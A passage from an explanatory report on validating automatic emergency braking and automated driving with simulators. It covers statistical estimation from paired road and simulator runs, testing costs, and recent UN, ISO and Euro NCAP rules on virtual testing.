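| 0.61 | 202 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 175 | 184 |

The row for 0.61 uses the correlation between the simulated and real safety verdicts in the table from Fremont and colleagues. Even that value is on the high side, because they drew a third of their track runs from versions that were unsafe in simulation, while only 2 per cent of the simulated encounters were unsafe. If the simulator made errors at the same rates when 2 per cent of encounters were unsafe, the correlation would drop to about 0.3, and unlimited simulation would help only as much as about 10 per cent more road runs.

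Luo and colleagues also found weaker correlations in other experiments. In one, they used a simple simulation, in which other road users follow fixed paths, to predict the results of a more computationally demanding one in which they react. The correlation was only 0.43 for whether the time to collision fell below one second at intersections. In another, they tested how well a four-legged robot kept to a commanded speed. The correlation between simulated and real errors was 0.07, and 400 extra simulations reduced the variance by less than half a per cent.

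Engineers can try to raise a low correlation by training a small network to predict the real result from the simulated one and a description of the situation. For the robot, this raised the correlation to 0.62. Luo and colleagues write that the same precision would have taken 38 per cent more real tests without simulation. But they trained the network on 50 of the 200 pairs, which then couldn't contribute to the estimate. The variance was only 6 per cent lower than if they had averaged all 200 real tests, about the same reduction as 12 more tests would give. The method helps more when engineers can train the network on pairs from other situations, as Luo and colleagues did in some of their driving experiments.

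### What a biased simulator spoils

A constant error in the simulator does not affect the estimate. In the example with 100 road runs, the simulator overestimated the distance by 2 metres in both the paired and the extra runs, so the error cancelled when the engineers subtracted one average from the other. If the simulator exaggerates all differences by half, a smaller β compensates. Errors that vary at random between situations lower the correlation, which reduces the gain from using the simulator but does not bias the estimate.

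The estimate shifts if the simulator's error differs between the paired and the extra runs. Suppose a company drives all its pairs on dry roads but runs all its extra simulations on wet ones, where the simulator overestimates the distance by a metre more than on dry roads. With the best β for 138 pairs and 781 extra runs, and similar spreads on the road and in simulation, the corrected average is then about 0.85 metres too high. This error is twice the standard error that Luo and colleagues report, and the company couldn't detect it from the calculation.

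Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes random draws from the traffic of interest, while companies tend to collect interesting or dangerous situations. If both samples overrepresent night driving to the same extent, the corrected average is precise but describes traffic with too much night driving. Engineers can reweight the runs, as in importance sampling, if they know the true share of each driving condition.

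A third problem arises when engineers tune the simulator on the same road runs that they use as pairs. The simulated results will then match these runs better than they match new runs, so the correlation will look too high and the error range too narrow. Engineers should keep the pairs out of the tuning, just as they keep test recordings out of training. They also need new pairs after a substantial software update, since the simulator may predict the new braking behaviour badly even if it predicted the old behaviour well.

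### Crashes that the road sample doesn't contain

To estimate a crash rate, engineers would record 1 for a run that ends in a crash and 0 for any other. If no road run ends in a crash, the correlation with the simulator is undefined because the road results are all 0. Luo and colleagues' estimator would set β to zero and return a crash rate of zero with a standard error of zero, which is absurd. The engineers have learned only what the event-free formula gives them, and more simulations would not change that.

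They could set β to 1 by assumption. But if the paired simulations contain no crashes either, the corrected crash rate equals the simulator's crash rate in the extra runs. The road runs then have no effect on the result, and its calculated error leaves out the simulation gap.

Tests of good systems often record no collisions. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) describes 44 track tests of prototypes from PROSPECT, a project on protecting pedestrians and cyclists. The prototypes avoided every collision, and the researchers used the results to update simulated estimates of the systems' benefit. Even if all 44 tests had been random runs of a single system, they would show with 95 per cent confidence only that it avoids at least 93 per cent of such collisions.

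Suppose a company had enough crashes to measure the correlation, r. For rare events that are equally frequent on the road and in simulation, r is roughly the share of real crashes that the simulator reproduces in the same encounter. RAND calculated that measuring a fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent takes 8.8 billion miles. A simulator that reproduced nine out of ten fatal crashes could save at most 81 per cent of those miles, leaving at least 1.7 billion to drive. If it reproduced half of them, at least 6.6 billion would remain.

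Chance limits the correlation even when the simulator is perfect. One version that Fremont and colleagues tested was unsafe in two of its four track runs. If every dangerous encounter had a 50% chance of ending in a crash, a perfect simulator would reproduce only about half of the real crashes, and the correlation would be about 0.5. Running each simulation many times and averaging the results would raise the correlation to about 0.7 at most.

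The crash rate on the road also has a part that simulated crashes can't reveal:

road crash rate = (share of encounters that crash in simulation × share of these that crash on the road) + (share that are safe in simulation × share of these that crash on the road)

The track tests by Fremont and colleagues show how large the second product can be. If we count unsafe runs instead of crashes, the first product is 2 per cent × 5/8, or 1.3 per cent, and the second is 98 per cent × 1/15, or 6.5 per cent. More than four-fifths of the unsafe runs would come from encounters that are safe in simulation. These figures are very rough, because the 1/15 rests on a single run and the researchers chose some of the safe versions because they were close to failure. But the problem is general, because nearly all encounters are safe in simulation. Even if only a tiny share of them lead to crashes on the road,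 those crashes can outnumber all the ones that the simulator predicts.

Measuring that rate takes as many road runs as testing the car directly, without a simulator. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 encounters that were safe in simulation ends in a real crash, a company needs to run about 30,000 such encounters on the road without a crash.

Matched runs can be more useful for AEB if engineers compare safety margins instead of crashes. Every run has a margin, so a few dozen pairs are enough to estimate the correlation between road and simulator margins and improve the estimate of the average. But the average doesn't determine how often the margin falls below zero, and Luo and colleagues leave such extreme outcomes to future work. To estimate that frequency, engineers would have to combine the corrected data with a method such as extreme value theory, which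 would still miss failures that happen without a near miss first.

Engineers therefore need a random sample of paired runs from ordinary encounters to estimate averages, and staged pairs with narrow simulated margins to measure how often the road and simulator verdicts differ near a crash. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for public benchmarks that report all four combinations of passing and failing, separately for routine cases and cases near the limit. Outsiders can rarely compile these figures, since 80 per cent of the studies in the review released no code, data or other test material.

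## What each route costs and what approval rules require

Matched runs can replace some road runs, but a company saves money only if the road runs it avoids would have cost more than the simulator. The company also has to produce the kinds of evidence approval authorities require, even if it could answer the same question more cheaply another way.

### The price of a kilometre

Huang and colleagues quote a 2013 estimate by Akamatsu and colleagues that a field test with ordinary drivers costs at least 10 million US dollars. The quotation doesn't list what that cost includes.

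The EU gave the euroFOT trial almost €14 million, according to *The life-saving real world results of intelligent vehicle systems* from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service. Spread over 35 million km, that is about €0.40 per km. The total cost was higher, because the funding programme normally covered only half to three-quarters of a partner's research costs. If that share applied here, the total was €19 million to €28 million, or €0.53 to €0.80 per km.

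Drivers in euroFOT's German fleet used their own cars for their own journeys, but in a validation drive before release, the company has to pay the drivers. A driver who costs €30 an hour and averages 50 km/h adds €0.60 per km. If the car, fuel and recorders cost another €0.40, the total is €1 per km. The table applies both rates to the distances calculated earlier.

| Test | Distance | At €0.40 per km | At €1 per km |
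|---|---|---|---|
| Customary validation drive for driver assistance | 2 million km | €0.8 million | €2 million |
| False activations of AEB, event-free | 7.9 million km | €3.2 million | €7.9 million |
| False activations, 80% power if AEB is twice as good as the limit | 51 million km | €21 million | €51 million |
| Deaths, event-free (275 million miles) | 443 million km | €177 million | €443 million |
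| 20% fewer deaths, 80% power (11 billion miles) | 17.7 billion km | €7.1 billion | €17.7 billion |

A large carmaker can afford to road-test AEB for false activations, but no company would spend billions road-testing a single version of an automated driving system. Measuring a 20 per cent reduction in rear-end crashes would take a billion or more miles and cost over €640 million, even at the lower rate.

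The true cost per kilometre could differ from both columns. Prices have risen since euroFOT ended in 2012, and RAND's hypothetical fleet averages 25 mph, which raises the driver's share from €0.60 to €0.75 per km. But part of euroFOT's budget paid for planning, questionnaires and analysis, and those costs would not grow in proportion to distance.

A carmaker may be able to avoid nearly all of the driving cost of measuring false activations. It can run new AEB software in cars it has already sold and record when the software would have braked, without giving it control of the brakes. If 100,000 customers each drive 15,000 km a year, they cover 7.9 million km in about two days. The cars need the same sensors as the new model and enough computing power to run both the old and new software. This method can't measure the new software's effect on crashes or deaths, because the software never controls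 the car.

### Paying to keep the recordings

Resimulation is cheap only if the company already has the raw sensor data. euroFOT generated more than 100 terabytes, or about 3 megabytes per km. Suppose an AEB test instead stores the full camera and radar signals at 200 megabytes a second. At 50 km/h, that is 14 gigabytes per km, or 114 petabytes for the whole event-free test. If storage costs €5 per terabyte per month, keeping that data costs €6.8 million a year, nearly as much as the €7.9 million the company spent on the drive.

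Replaying the drive in real time takes about 160,000 hours of processing. At €1 an hour, that costs €0.16 million for each new software version. A company with six new versions a year would pay about €7.8 million for storage and replays, compared with €47 million for six new drives. With one new version a year, it would save less than €1 million. It could store only the scenes in which the old software came close to braking, but the new software might brake falsely in a scene that wasn't stored.

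Replaying also saves time. A thousand processors could finish in a week, while RAND's fleet of 100 cars would need nearly three months to drive the same distance.

### What a simulator costs to build and keep

Hand-built and learned simulators need many of the same things, but in different amounts.

| Cost | Hand-built simulator | Learned simulator | When the company pays again |
|---|---|---|---|
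| Engineers | Writing and tuning models of the car, sensors and traffic | Preparing data, training and checking networks | New cars, sensors or types of road |
| Licences | Simulation software and road maps | Rendering software, maps, rights to outside recordings | Often every year |
| Measurements | Tests of tyres, brakes and sensors | Recorded drives | New tyres, brakes or sensors |
| Labelling | Little | Marking road users in the recordings | New recordings |
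| Computing | Test runs | Training and test runs | Retraining, and each version of the tested software |
| Validation | Matched road or track runs | Matched runs, plus recordings kept out of training | Any substantial change to the simulator or the tested software |

The size of a learned simulator largely determines its cost. A small network that models a car's braking can train on an ordinary computer with data from a few drives. The data needs almost no labelling because the car already logs its speed and brake pressure. Large neural simulators need far more data. At 50 km/h and €1 per km, recording 1,800 hours of driving costs €90,000, while recording the 80,000 hours that NVIDIA used for its Alpamayo driving model would cost €4 million. A company that already operates a fleet gets most of this data as a by-product.

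Validation doesn't become cheaper when a model is trained on less data. Engineers need as many matched runs to measure the simulation gap equally well for a model fitted to ten drives as for one trained on a whole fleet's records. For a small simulator, these runs can cost more than everything else combined.

### When the simulator breaks even

Let F be the cost of building the simulator. For each software version, the company would need N road or track runs without the simulator and n with it, at a cost of c per run. It also makes m simulated runs at a cost of s each, and spends u on updating and rechecking the simulator. The number of versions it must test before it recovers the building cost is

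F / [c × (N − n) − s × m − u]

If the amount in square brackets is zero or negative, the company never recovers the cost.

For example, suppose a carmaker measures the average safety margin of each new AEB version in staged runs on a track. Each track run costs €500 for the track, staff and dummy, and each simulated run costs €1. In Sim2Val's test at intersections, 138 matched runs and 781 extra simulations gave the same precision as 807 road events. With the same numbers, the carmaker would avoid 669 track runs, worth €334,500, and pay €919 for 919 simulations.

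This example assumes that a large simulator costs €2 million to build and €50,000 to update and recheck for each version, while a small one fitted to a few drives costs €100,000 to build and €10,000 per version. These are not published prices. The first row of the table uses the saving reported in Sim2Val, and the other rows use the control variate formula.

| Correlation between track and simulator | Track runs avoided per version | Versions to recover €2 million | Versions to recover €100,000 |
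|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 669 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 305 | 20 | 1 |
| 0.61 | 64 | Never | 5 |
| 0.5 | 37 | Never | 14 |

The small simulator is a good investment even if it is only moderately accurate, but the large one has to be both accurate and widely used. At a correlation of 0.61, the carmaker avoids track runs worth €32,000 per version but spends €50,000 on upkeep. Even unlimited free simulation would raise the saving to only about €41,000.

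The price of a track run matters much more than the price of computing. At a correlation of 0.9, raising the cost of a simulated run from €1 to €10 increases the break-even point for the large simulator from 20 versions to 22, while raising the cost of a track run from €500 to €2,000 reduces it to four. A simulator is therefore most likely to save money where track runs are expensive, for example when they need several moving dummies or particular weather.

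The result also depends on what the carmaker wants to know. Showing that AEB misses fewer than one obstacle in 10,000 takes about 30,000 real runs, and a simulator that may not reproduce those misses doesn't reduce that number. The number of runs avoided, N − n, is then zero, so savings on runs never cover the cost of even a cheap simulator.

The formula leaves out the value of finding faults early. If a recall costs €500 per car, avoiding one recall of 4,000 cars would pay for the large simulator. For many companies, avoiding recalls may be the better financial reason to build one, but nobody can know beforehand which faults it will find.

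### The new UN rules for automated driving

In June 2026, a UN forum that sets vehicle rules adopted two regulations on automated driving systems. UN Regulation 185 covers type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle model before it goes on sale. Countries that apply this regulation recognise each other's approvals. Other countries, such as the United States, can write Global Technical Regulation 26 into their own law. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the two regulations the first global ones for fully autonomous driving systems.

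Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it takes effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. Global Technical Regulation 26 passed on 24 June (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*), but it doesn't bind carmakers directly. Each country starts its own process for adopting all or part of such a text, and notifies the UN forum if it cannot (NHTSA, 2026, *Notice and Request for Comment*).

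Manufacturers must test in simulation, on tracks and in real traffic, according to *ADS* (2026), a summary of the global text by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. London argues in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that simulation is no longer optional. London works for a company that sells simulators, but the summary supports this reading. Because tests in real traffic are also required, a manufacturer can't replace all of its road tests with simulation, however accurate the simulator is.

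The UN texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The manufacturer therefore has to justify its choice of road miles, track runs and simulations instead of completing a prescribed distance. Countries may add their own requirements. China's representative said the country's rules would build on the global text but go into more detail.

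An automated driving system must perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This benchmark is stricter than the average driver, but a manufacturer can't calculate an event-free distance from it because the crash rate of such drivers is unknown.

### How authorities check a simulator

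The draft global text would require manufacturers to show that their test environments are credible. Regulators would assess whether the environments are suitable and could demand demonstrations, audits or further tests, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). An amendment proposed in June, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain (the simulator and the software around it) and identify its limitations.

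The authority's own confirmatory tests may also be virtual. Under an explanatory proposal for Regulation 185, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, these tests are expected to stay within what the toolchain can simulate. But if the authority uses the manufacturer's simulator, its tests will repeat that simulator's errors. An independent check requires track or road runs, or a different simulator.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK pointed out in September 2026 that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment instructions, and vice versa. A workshop on implementing the rules first met in October. Until it produces common interpretations, two authorities could judge the same simulation evidence differently.

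Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles after release. The European Commission presented research on indicators for this purpose, using recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near crashes. An indicator's score measures how well it separates crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832. Both are useful warning signs, but stretches of normal driving outnumber crashes by millions to one, so nearly all alarms would come from harmless driving.

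### Driver assistance and conditional automation

Approval rules for driver assistance already provide for virtual evidence. UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that help with steering and speed while the driver stays responsible, has one annex on physical tests and another on judging the credibility of virtual toolchains. The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles also set criteria for assessing results from virtual toolchains. Both texts are on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

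Regulators are working on common rules for virtual tests of other systems. At a workshop in May 2026, most participants wanted to base the rules on the new text for automated driving instead of UN Regulation 152, which covers AEB in cars, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026). They still had to agree on how to treat uncertainty, what safety margins to require and what skills auditors need. A large safety margin could cancel what carmakers save by using a simulator.

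In conditional automation (Level 3), the car drives itself but the driver must take over when asked. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification on the safety of automated driving, according to which roughly as much road driving is appropriate for Level 3 as for current Level 2 systems. They object that the usual statistical calculation would require an infeasible distance for higher levels of automation.

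Driving the customary 2 million km without a death would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the system's death rate is no more than about 220 times that of human drivers in the US. A drive of this length can still reveal common faults, but the draft guidance should not lead an authority to accept it as proof of a low death rate.

### What ISO/PAS 34506 qualifies

ISO/PAS 34506, a voluntary specification published on 7 October 2026, is the first international scheme for qualifying virtual test environments for automated driving. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, an assessor examines the simulator's performance, its development process and how testers use it. The assessment can support an application under Regulation 185 but doesn't replace the regulation's requirements.

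For a learned simulator, a performance check could compare matched road and simulator runs. A check of the development process could establish which recordings the engineers used for training and which they kept for testing. A check on use could establish whether testers simulate situations far outside the training data, such as an emergency stop when the model was trained on parking manoeuvres. Some simulators would pass one check and fail another, since even an accurate simulator gives misleading results when engineers use it for the wrong purpose.

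The ISO document covers simulators with and without feedback from the tested system, but not the validation of individual models of sensors or vehicle motion (ISO, 2026). The focus on the whole simulator makes sense because, in the electric car model fitted to 16 parking manoeuvres, the accuracy of a single part was a poor guide to the accuracy of the whole. Engineers still need to test the parts separately, because a brake model that responds too early can hide the error in a tyre model with too little grip.

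### Virtual tests at Euro NCAP

Euro NCAP, a European organisation that rates the safety of new cars for buyers, has accepted some simulated results since January 2026. Its ratings are not legal approvals, but Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025) gives numerical limits for how far a simulator may differ from reality:

1. The carmaker describes its simulator and compares it with its own physical tests.
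2. It simulates the rating tests and predicts the car's results.
3. Euro NCAP picks some of these tests at random and runs them physically.
4. At least 75 per cent of the physical checks in each group of scenarios must match the simulation closely enough. Otherwise Euro NCAP rejects the simulation evidence for that group, though the carmaker may simulate again.

For a car approaching a vehicle in its lane, the protocol allows the time to collision when AEB starts braking to differ by up to 0.2 seconds between the physical test and the simulation. The remaining distance may differ by up to 1 metre and the impact speed by up to 1 metre per second (3.6 km/h). These limits are provisional.

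The timing limit alone would allow large errors in impact speed. If a car travelling at 50 km/h brakes at 8 metres per second squared just in time to stop, braking 0.2 seconds later leads to an impact at 24 km/h. The limit on impact speed would catch this error, but the rules allow a quarter of the checks to exceed the limits, so one serious mismatch might not lead to rejection.

These limits don't apply to a further set of tests, which the protocol calls the extended range. In those tests, the simulated acceleration curve only has to score at least 0.5 for similarity to the measured one. Before calculating the score, Euro NCAP shifts the simulated curve so that AEB starts braking at the same moment in both. A simulator that brakes half a second too early, which is 7 metres at 50 km/h, could therefore still get a good score.

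More physical checks also make an inaccurate simulator less likely to pass by chance. If Euro NCAP checked four tests in a group, a simulator that matched reality only half the time would have a 31 per cent chance of getting at least three right. If it checked eight, the chance of getting at least six right would be 14 per cent. A simulator that matched reality 90 per cent of the time would have about a 95 per cent chance of reaching either threshold.

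The largest gap is in perception. Carmakers may assume perfect perception in simulation, as Volvo's simulator does with its ideal sensors, so only the physical tests can reveal when a system fails to detect something.

A small learned simulator could meet these requirements. The protocol allows a simplified vehicle model if it includes the relevant behaviour, and doesn't restrict how engineers obtain that model. For a stationary vehicle ahead, the carmaker's own comparison must cover the marked corner cases in a grid of 35 tests, plus three to five others. A braking model fitted to a few drives may be accurate enough for this. However, physically running nine of the 35 tests instead of all of them saves only €13,000 at the track price assumed above, so the carmaker would need about eight such grids to recover €100,000.

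### Learned simulators under the rules

Neither the summaries of the UN texts nor Euro NCAP's protocol distinguishes learned simulators from hand-built ones, so a manufacturer would have to show that a learned simulator is credible for its purpose, as with any other simulator. Highways News quotes Wayve, a developer of automated driving software, as hoping that ISO/PAS 34506 will come to cover the latest simulation methods, which suggests that the specification doesn't yet cover them fully.

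A manufacturer may struggle to define the scope of a learned simulator. Engineers can list the speeds, loads and road surfaces in the recordings used to fit a car model to braking tests, but a similar list for a world model trained on a vast collection of general videos wouldn't show which unusual obstacles the model can simulate correctly. The manufacturer could limit its claims to situations where it has compared the model with real runs, but then it couldn't use most of the situations the simulator can generate as approval evidence.

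In October 2026, regulators discussed Japan's proposal to review how the UN rules should treat end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does the whole driving task. The summary on GlobalAutoRegs lists concerns about limited insight into decisions, poor reproducibility and difficulty finding the cause of an accident. A neural simulator can raise the same concerns. If it generates a crash that engineers can't reproduce, they can't easily tell whether the car or the simulator was at fault.

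Further guidance will take time. The European Commission has listed testing questions that the first versions of the UN rules left out, and the working group is planning its next round of work for 2026 to 2028. In the US, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and has proposed a chapter on advanced testing methods, with comments open until 31 July 2027.

Retraining may become the largest expense. When engineers correct a tyre formula in a hand-built simulator, they can usually identify which tests it affects. Retraining a large network can change its output in any scene, so engineers may have to repeat all the matched runs. The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI in vehicles through a company's procedures for data, testing and changes, so that not every model update would need a new approval. If regulators did the same for simulators, retraining would become cheaper, but they would have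 to trust the company to notice when a new version was less accurate.
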